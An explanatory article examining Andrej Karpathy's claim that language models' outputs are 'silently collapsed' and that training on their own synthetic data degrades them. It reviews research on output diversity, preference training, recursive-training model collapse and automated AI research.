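# Karpathy's "silently collapsed" objection to AI self-improvement through synthetic data

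## What did Karpathy argue, and what does it have to do with self-improving AI?

The "silently collapsed" objection is that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot get much better by training on text it wrote itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot, made the argument in October 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any valuable job as well as a person.) He said that each piece of a model's output looks fine on its own, but all the pieces together cover only a small part of what one could say. A model that trains on too much of this output gets worse.

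People who expect very fast AI progress often expect it to come from a self-improvement loop, in which each model's output helps to make a better model. In the simplest version, a model would write its own training data. Human writing is finite, but a model can keep producing more text. If that text were good training material, a lab could turn computing power more or less directly into better models, though it would be harder than that if Karpathy is right.

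### The basics

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To produce an answer, the software repeatedly draws a token at random according to the probabilities and appends it, a process called sampling. One model can therefore give many different answers to the same prompt, and a reader can't tell how many from just one.

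Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Low entropy means that a model produces the same few outputs most of the time. A model that tells a thousand jokes equally often has an entropy of about 10 bits, and one that tells three jokes equally often has about 1.6 bits. A model that tells one joke 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each has only 0.8 bits, even though it tells eleven different jokes.

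Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of mostly human text. Karpathy describes base models as autocomplete. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, partly by having it imitate example conversations and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and each attempt is scored, for instance by comparing the result with a known answer. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely.

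Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote instead of people.

### What he said in the interview

Patel had asked what the machine equivalent of daydreaming or reflection might be, and suspected that simply training a model on its own reflections would not work well. Karpathy answered by comparing how models and people read a book. A model "reads" a book in training by predicting the next token, and picks up some knowledge from doing so. A person uses the book as a set of prompts to think about it, argue about it at a book club, and fit it to what they already know. Karpathy would love to see a training stage in which a model does something like this.

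Karpathy said that a model will get much worse if it keeps training on its own written thoughts about a book, even though each one looks great, because "all of the samples you get from models are silently collapsed". The collapse is silent because you can't see it in any one sample. The samples take up "a very tiny manifold of the possible space of thoughts about content", where a manifold is a thin surface inside a much larger space. An easy way to notice this is to ask ChatGPT for a joke, as he said it has only about three. He described people as noisier than models but "not biased, in a statistical sense".

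That last remark matters more to the argument than it seems to, because collecting more samples averages out noise but not bias. A thousand readers will give a wider range of reactions to a chapter than ten will, but a thousand reactions from a collapsed model cover roughly the same range as its first ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it sets one model against many people, and one person asked for a joke ten times will also repeat themselves.

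Patel asked why this mattered for synthetic data, and Karpathy went back to the book. He said that if you ask a model to think about a chapter, the result is reasonable, but if you ask ten times, all ten results are the same. Several research groups have since measured how far this is true. Patel concluded that you can't keep scaling up reflection on the same material and expect returns. Karpathy agreed in substance and added that if you train on too much of your own output, "you actually collapse".

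He then said there may be no fundamental solution, and that people have the same problem. In his account, children say shocking things because they haven't yet learned what people normally say, while adults revisit the same thoughts, learn more slowly, and get worse as they age. Patel brought up a theory that dreams evolved to prevent this sort of overfitting by putting us in situations unlike our daily lives. Karpathy found it interesting and added that people should always seek entropy in their lives, for example by talking to others.

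Patel suggested fixing the collapse by widening the model's distribution over next tokens. Karpathy mentioned entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. He guessed that such methods don't work so well in practice, "because right now the models are collapsed". But he then gave another explanation, that the labs don't put much into diversity because most of the tasks people want from models don't need it and diverse output is harder to evaluate. If the labs never tried hard, the narrowness of their models is very weak evidence that the fixes fail. By the end of the exchange, Karpathy seemed to favour the second explanation, saying that we are "shooting ourselves in the foot" and that possibly the labs should try harder.

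Patel then said that Karpathy had called the problem fundamental. Karpathy replied, "I don't know if it's super fundamental", and he wasn't sure he had meant to say so. He had not run the experiments. He thought you probably could push entropy up, but that the model might then drift too far from normal language, use extremely rare words and start to make up its own language. The formula for H shows why this is a risk, since a new idea and a new string of gibberish count the same in it. He more or less concluded that "controlling the distribution is just tricky".

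Karpathy's claim was much softer than the version that circulates. He stated flatly that models are narrow and that long training on their own output makes them worse. He was less certain about whether anyone can fix this, moving within six minutes from "possibly no fundamental solution" to "probably not trivial", and he called it a research problem throughout.

### Three things called collapse

Patel's questions and the episode's summary use the term "model collapse" for all of this. Karpathy mostly says "collapsed", and uses the word for more than one thing.

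*Mode collapse* is the narrow range of answers that one finished model gives to a prompt. The three jokes and the ten identical reflections are examples of it, and the phrase "silently collapsed" refers to it. You can observe it without training anything.

Over successive rounds of training on model output, rare content disappears first, and then quality falls. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this *model collapse*. When Karpathy warns that you "actually collapse" if you train on too much of your own stuff, he has moved from describing mode collapse to describing something like model collapse.

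*Entropy collapse* is the fall in a model's output entropy during reinforcement learning. It comes up only indirectly in the interview, when Patel remarks that reinforcement learning actively penalises a model for being creative and Karpathy says yes.

One of these can occur without the others. A model may tell only three jokes and never be trained on them. Even if a model's output is varied, its successors may lose the rare content if they are trained on too few samples of that output.

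### The argument, and how much of it is his

Put in order, the case against self-improvement by synthetic data runs like this:

1. A finished model's answers to a given prompt fall within a small part of the range of good answers, though each looks fine by itself.
2. So more and more samples on the same material add little that is new.
3. A model that trains for long on such samples gets worse.
4. Nobody has an easy way to widen the samples without also letting in nonsense.
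5. A self-improvement loop requires a model to train for long on its own output.
6. Therefore a model cannot improve itself simply by writing its own training data.

Steps 1 and 3 are Karpathy's, and he stated them without hedging. Step 2 is in his ten reflections, though Patel put it into words. Step 4 is also Karpathy's, but with the hesitation described above. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences. Karpathy was explaining why models can't yet learn by reflection as people do, and self-improvement did not come up in that part of the conversation.

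There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. Suppose a model with parameters θ trains on its own samples, with nothing added and nothing filtered out. Training moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(x) for each sample x, where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to θ. The average of that over the model's own samples is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

So on average, training doesn't initially push the model in any direction. Narrow samples from an equally narrow model are useless but not harmful. The model gets worse only if something else happens. For example, rare outputs might be missing from a finite sample by chance and so lose probability, or a broad base model might learn from the much narrower output of its post-trained descendant. Both are plausible, but step 3 needs experimental evidence, which the three jokes don't provide.

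Karpathy also doesn't object to synthetic data as such. Elsewhere in the interview he says that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, "works extremely well", and that almost every small model comes from it. He wants intelligent models to clean up the training data for future ones. Later, discussing culture, he asks why a model can't write a book for other models to read. He also calls self-play, the method by which the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, an extremely powerful idea that nobody had yet convincingly brought to language models. He suggests that models could make their own training material this way, with one inventing increasingly hard problems and another learning to solve them. When Patel asks what stands in the way, Karpathy doesn't mention collapse, but says that the models are still "savant kids", with perfect memories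 and not much idea of what they are doing.

His reason for expecting slower progress was also different. He had just built nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and had found coding models of little help. Patel observed that this weakness seemed relevant because, in the usual story of an AI explosion, AI automates AI research. Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were a bit longer, saying models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". This weakness may resemble collapse, though Karpathy didn't make the connection himself. When he deliberately wrote his own code for synchronising several graphics processors, the models kept suggesting the standard tool, which looks a lot like a pull towards the most typical answer.

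Karpathy expects recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. "Of course it's going to recursively self-improve", he told Patel. He regards it as business as usual, a continuation of compilers, search engines and code editors, which all helped engineers build the next round of tools.

### Two routes to self-improvement

An AI system could try to improve itself by training on text it wrote, or by doing AI research, which means writing training code, running experiments and keeping whatever works. Karpathy's objection is about training data, so it applies to the first approach. It doesn't directly apply to the second, because that research produces better training methods, and the next model may still learn from human text.

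Karpathy himself built a small example of automated research called autoresearch, which he released in March 2026 (Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). A coding agent (a language model that can edit and run programs) may change only one file, which holds the training code for a small language model. It tries to improve one number and has a fixed time limit for each experiment. It follows instructions in a plain text file on what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The whole setup is 630 lines. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. When Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

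Karpathy had already tuned that code by hand, with two decades of practice. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026), he tells the host, Sarah Guo, that he hadn't expected the agent to find anything, but it caught settings he had forgotten or tuned badly.

The agent's writing never becomes training text here. Which changes stay depends on a measurement, and the 680 or so experiments that produced no improvement used only computing time. Narrowness could still hurt, since an agent that keeps proposing the same few ideas will eventually run out of improvements, but it wouldn't corrupt the training data.

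There are reasons not to make too much of autoresearch. Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not itself. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically searching over model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older searches were useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. He also expects every leading lab to do the same at scale. But he readily acknowledged on No Priors that autoresearch doesn't work for anything you can't evaluate.

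This kind of work is already a large part of the business at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also describes a test similar to a small version of autoresearch, in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The document also says that Claude remains much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

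In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and collaborates on more than 90%, but runs none of the measured work entirely alone, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude models rate how automated each kind of task was, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By that measure, Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. The figures would be more convincing if the rating had not been done by Claude itself.

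METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's progress. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the low end is an acceleration, and Karpathy's remarks about jokes and book reflections don't rule it out.

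### A reply, and Karpathy's later remarks

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He wished Karpathy's answer about collapse had been five minutes longer, or fifty. He wrote that, from a naive perspective, the problem looks like a "skill issue", and that he would want to try many things. He didn't list them, so this is more of a hunch than a rebuttal, but it is consistent with Karpathy's own guess that labs hadn't put much effort into diversity.

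Mowshowitz thinks it makes sense for people to narrow as they age, because they can explore while they have time to use what they find and later exploit what they know. He suspects that if their time weren't limited, people who wanted to could avoid collapse more or less indefinitely. If he is right, the human analogy no longer supports the idea that collapse is unavoidable, and narrowness looks like a trade-off that someone could make differently. Labs that give up variety for reliable answers would be making a similar trade-off.

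Karpathy returned to the jokes on No Priors in March 2026. He said that if you ask the best available model for a joke, you still get the one about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up, as you did three or four years earlier. Yet the same models will work for hours on a programming task and "move mountains". His explanation was that nobody is optimising the jokes, so reinforcement learning doesn't improve them, whereas labs can train hard on anything they can check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests.

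This repeats his October diagnosis, without the suggestion that there may be no solution. The jokes are also a poor gauge of general progress, because by his own account they didn't change while the models improved tremendously at other things. Whether training on checked answers avoids the harm or only hides it is a separate question. His view of coding models had changed more. In October they had been of little use to him on nanochat. By March he had hardly typed a line of code since December, and when an agent failed he tended to blame his own instructions, calling it a "skill issue".

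On 19 May 2026, Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he joined the pre-training team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research.

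## Do language models really give almost the same answer every time?

Karpathy's claim of three jokes was a mild exaggeration. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, using ten wordings of the request and a new conversation each time. Over 90% were the same 25 jokes. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, came up 140 times. The atom joke that Karpathy was still getting in March 2026 was the fourth most common.

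The counts for those 25 jokes have an entropy of about 3.9 bits, the same as a model that tells 15 jokes equally often. ChatGPT was therefore much closer to Karpathy's three jokes than to a thousand. But this result covers only one chatbot in early 2023, and models may repeat themselves unusually often when telling jokes.

### How narrow are the answers?

Repeated jokes are easy to count because they have the same punchline. For other text, researchers usually measure similarity with embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts.

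For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts based on real requests to chatbots, and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

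It's hard to tell from this how bad the problem is. Random pairs of answers to different prompts have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a style whatever ideas they contain. In their study, pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in general passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real repetition, but less than the original comparison suggests.

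Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the measurement itself. They got an average of 0.805 from 15 newer models. They also sorted 750 metaphors about time and found that 80.5% compared it to a river. Others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. The models gave almost the same answer every time for trees, where 95% of the answers were oak, but not for virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up just 23%. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in only 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category.

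### Are people any more varied?

Karpathy called people noisier than models but not biased, which is hard to test. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Parikh avoided this problem by using word lists that American undergraduates produced in about 2004. In 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students named an oak. In the 14 categories that allow a comparison with one vote per model, the models' votes were about as spread out as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The gap is large, but the experiment isn't perfectly matched because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

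The students were biased too. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, which came up only twice in 820 model answers. Karpathy is right that a crowd of people gives more varied answers than a model, but he is wrong if he means that people have no systematic leanings, since a thousand American students would give a very lopsided sample of the world's countries.

Studies of longer text have found a similar lack of variety. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, found that 20 leading models produced significantly less diverse output than human writers. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash repeated themselves less when the prompt asked for diversity, but their output was still more homogeneous than human writing, by 66% in shared wording and 27% in embeddings. Giving models the personas of particular writers didn't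 close the gap either in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), where no group of personas reached the human range of variety on metaphors.

### Are newer models less repetitive?

Language models mostly don't give almost the same answer every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of content and form to compare fifteen open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, 17 moved towards more repetition. These models are fairly small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

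Evidence is mixed on whether models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that answers from different companies' models grew more alike across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, but they measured similarity only with embeddings. Qiu and colleagues also found that models converged by that measure, but when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the models had become less alike. In the *One-Word Census*, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of Anthropic's recent Claude models became less so.

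Karpathy's argument depends mainly on how much one model repeats itself. Similarity between models matters if a lab hopes to get variety by mixing the output of several.

### Why does post-training narrow a model?

One cause is preference training. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements as a number, the reward r(y) for answer y. Training then pushes the model towards answers with high rewards, while a penalty of strength β pulls it back towards the base model. The distribution that best balances the two is

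π(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the base model is equally likely to tell two jokes, and the reward for one is 0.1 higher. If β is 0.05, the odds become exp(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, so a 50–50 split turns into 88–12. A gap of 0.2 would make the odds about 55 to 1. Training that works as designed can therefore turn a slight preference into near-constant repetition.

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula leaves their odds alone. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers don't get equal rewards, because raters like familiar text. They model the reward as true quality q(y) plus α · log base(y), where α is the strength of the taste for familiarity and the base model's probability stands in for how familiar the text is. Putting this into the formula gives

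π(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Any α above zero sharpens the whole distribution. For example, suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%.

A test of this preference used 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same correctness score. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful on average, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Some of this preference could reflect real quality, because familiar phrasing may also be clearer.

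Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, probably reduces variety more than the preference training that follows it, at least in models whose developers publish each stage of training. In one such model, OLMo 3.1 32B, Parikh measured 3.19 bits of entropy per category in the base model, 1.35 after fine-tuning, and 1.15 after preference training. Part of the first drop comes from the base model learning to answer the question at all.

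The content of the training examples also affects how much variety a model loses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output variety in smaller Olmo 3 models across 15 tasks. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning on reasoning that only two other models had written. Developers then retrained it on examples from a wider mix of sources, which reduced the loss to 38%.

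Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which were worth losing. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss was in variety among correct answers, compared with 83% on an instruction-following test. In story writing, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 different stories, and 16 from the post-trained models contained about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

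In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), models had to list words as unrelated to each other as possible. Instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 answers from 296 to 97. Someone who reads only one answer sees the improvement but not the loss of variety, which helps explain why the collapse is silent. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as a reason why the problem persists.

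### Is the variety gone or only hidden?

The formula for π(y) suggests that the variety is hidden, because sharpening makes less typical answers rare but doesn't bring their probability to zero. Raising the sampling temperature, T, is the obvious way to get them back. This setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. If the software drew whole answers at once, this would reverse the sharpening of equally good answers. But it draws one token at a time, and any draw could pick a bad token.

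Raising the temperature (T) can turn text into nonsense long before it makes different jokes about equally likely. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. At T = 2, the right token's probability falls to about 12%, and the text becomes nonsense. At the same temperature, a joke that starts at 0.1%, with another at 99.9%, rises only to about 3%.

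Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with a filter called min-p, which removes the least likely tokens at each step. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. Many users also can't rely on the temperature setting. When Parikh set it to 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

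Changing the prompt works better. In Verbalized Sampling, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces a typical distribution, which can be broad. They tested the method on poems with Tülu 3 70B, another model whose training stages are published. After preference training, ordinary prompting kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity and Verbalized Sampling kept about 66.8%, so the trained model still had much of the variety.

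Asking for probabilities may not add much diversity, however. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. The gain from adding probabilities was larger for poems and stories. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for a list of all the answers. A list has an advantage because the model can take account of the answers it has already written. Karpathy's ten identical reflections on a chapter came from asking ten times, and one request for ten different reflections would probably produce more variety.

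But a prompt can also draw the same few answers from different models. When 44 models in an earlier round of the census were asked for an unusual fruit, they answered durian 44% of the time, and three fruits made up 84% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt made answers more varied as measured by embeddings, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

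Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on synthetic data. They had two models write 1,000 competition maths questions, added worked solutions from a third model, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The small models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks before fine-tuning. Training on questions from ordinary prompting lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%.

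## Does a model get worse when it is trained on its own output?

The small models that fell to 30.6% on maths problems had only one round of training on narrow data, but Karpathy warns about a model that trains on its own output for a long time. The best-known evidence for his warning comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024).

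### The founding experiment

Shumailov's team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations made a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

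They measured quality by perplexity, which comes from the probability a model gives to each token of real text:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p(token))

A perplexity of 34 means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after. Later generations trained without any of the original text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which only makes sense if their perplexity rose by that much, to between 54 and 62. Those scores are much worse than 34 but still much better than 115.

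In another version, every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, because these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. But they also produced some text that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

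Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output hardly resembles the original data and usually has much less variety. A simple calculation shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains an obscure fact, and the next model learns from 1,000 sampled passages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and each model copies the frequencies it saw, no later model will produce the fact. A fact that appears in one passage in ten has practically no chance of being missing from the sample.

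This fills part of the gap between steps 2 and 3 of the argument, because it is a way that training a model on its own samples can harm the model, not just fail to improve it.

The language-model experiment is weaker evidence for this order than the arithmetic, because perplexity is an average over all the text. The experiment also added a bias towards likely text, on top of chance, by generating continuations with beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations at each step. Rare content was therefore missing before the next generation began training, much as it would be from Karpathy's "silently collapsed" samples. Beam search also tends to produce repetition, but when the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

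### Why the range shrinks

A bell curve can stand in for the model. Start with a curve with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of its spread), draw n numbers from it, and fit a new curve to them. The standard fit uses the numbers' own average, x̄, as the new mean and their average squared distance from x̄ as the new variance:

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is σ² and the second is σ²/n, so the expected variance is

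E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

The new curve is slightly too narrow because the sampled numbers lie closer to their own mean, x̄, than to the true mean. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the same factor for a single fit.

If every round replaces the old numbers with n new ones drawn from the latest curve, the expected variance is multiplied by the same factor each time. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. Most runs end lower, typically near 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the expected shrinkage in each round. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that even then the variance eventually goes to zero.

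Chance matters much less with more data. With a million samples per round, 99.99% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and labs train on far more than a million passages. If chance were the only problem, labs could mostly ignore it.

Karpathy's premise is that the samples are too narrow, however many there are. Temperature is a simple way to model this narrowing in the bell curve. Sampling at temperature T raises the curve to the power 1/T, which multiplies its variance by T. At T = 0.9, the variance after ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the original, even with unlimited samples. A slight narrowing in each round therefore removes about as much variance in ten rounds as chance does in 100 rounds with only 100 samples per round.

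This calculation is only an illustration. Language doesn't follow a bell curve, and a model's temperature acts on single tokens, not whole ideas. The calculation also leaves out human data, any selection of good samples, and any new text the model might be given between rounds.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that in an idealised loop with low-temperature sampling, a single output eventually dominates the dataset from almost any starting point.

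### What if the old data stays?

All of these loops throw away most or all of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was why the models got worse. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round they sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model, then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together.

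The error on test stories rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacing the old stories did more damage at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which fits Karpathy's concern about narrow samples, but keeping them prevented the rise at both temperatures. The models that kept the old stories also had more data to learn from, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equally large amount of purely synthetic text. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

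GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment's "real" data was already synthetic. A fixed source of data outside the loop protected the later models, and that data didn't have to be written by humans.

Gerstgrasser's team also worked out the error exactly for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If C is the error after the first round, then after n rounds it is

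replacing: C · n

accumulating: C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65 C

When new data replace the old, every round's new noise affects the fit in full. When the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of them, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times what one round adds when data are replaced.

Accumulating data also keeps a bell curve from collapsing. Turgeman and Tirer show that if the first fit uses 100 real numbers and all data are kept, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the original, no matter how much synthetic data is added. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the expected variance drops to 37% after 100 rounds.

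That bound assumes that each model samples faithfully from its own curve. Suppose each round instead adds a batch of the same size sampled at T = 0.9. Ignoring random sampling error, the variance falls to 81% of the original after ten rounds and 66% after 100, and it keeps falling more and more slowly. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead of being added to it, the variance would fall to 35% after ten rounds and 0.003% after 100.

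Keeping the old data doesn't preserve every detail, either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with models that generate pictures of faces. When they kept the old data, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, and the error rose slowly. A language model could lose the same kind of detail while its average error stays low.

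### Can a little synthetic data still do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more and more data can stop helping. They also study linear regression, but assume that the synthetic data follow a somewhat different relationship from the real data, and that this mismatch doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With unlimited data, the extra error is roughly

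extra error ≈ p² · mismatch

where p is the synthetic share. This error disappears only if p goes to zero, and more data can't average it out.

The harm can be small under this formula. At p = 1%, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. Performance still has a ceiling, but it may be too high to matter. In this theory, a large mismatch generally hurts larger models more, although the trend can reverse for models that are very large compared with their data.

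The two results are compatible because the teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser's team require a model's error to keep growing, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues require only that it stop falling. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, including growing error, shrinking variance, lost rare content and the appearance of made-up content. Researchers have even disagreed about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it considered this a collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team did not.

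By several of these definitions, the original language-model experiment doesn't show a collapse either. In its 2023 version, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study. They think synthetic data on the web is unlikely to ruin future models, because labs keep old data, add new data and filter what they use. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but don't know how much or how quickly.

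Schaeffer's team also calculated how long total collapse would take in a loop that replaces its data each round. If each model copies the frequencies in its sample, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. With as much text as the web contains, total collapse would take trillions of rounds. But the calculation assumes faithful sampling, so it doesn't cover the case Karpathy described. In the bell-curve illustration, sampling at a temperature of 0.9 removed most of the variance in ten rounds, regardless of the sample size.

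### Is one real data point enough?

In May 2026, King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* that a single data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases". The underlying study, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), covers exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve.

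In a loop without outside data, the averages that define such a model drift at random, with no tendency to return to their starting values. Eventually they reach an extreme where every sample has the same values for the quantities being averaged, and they stay there. One outside data point in every round can pull them back from the extreme, even if the model's own samples vastly outnumber it, because adding more of those samples weakens the drift as well as the outside point's influence.

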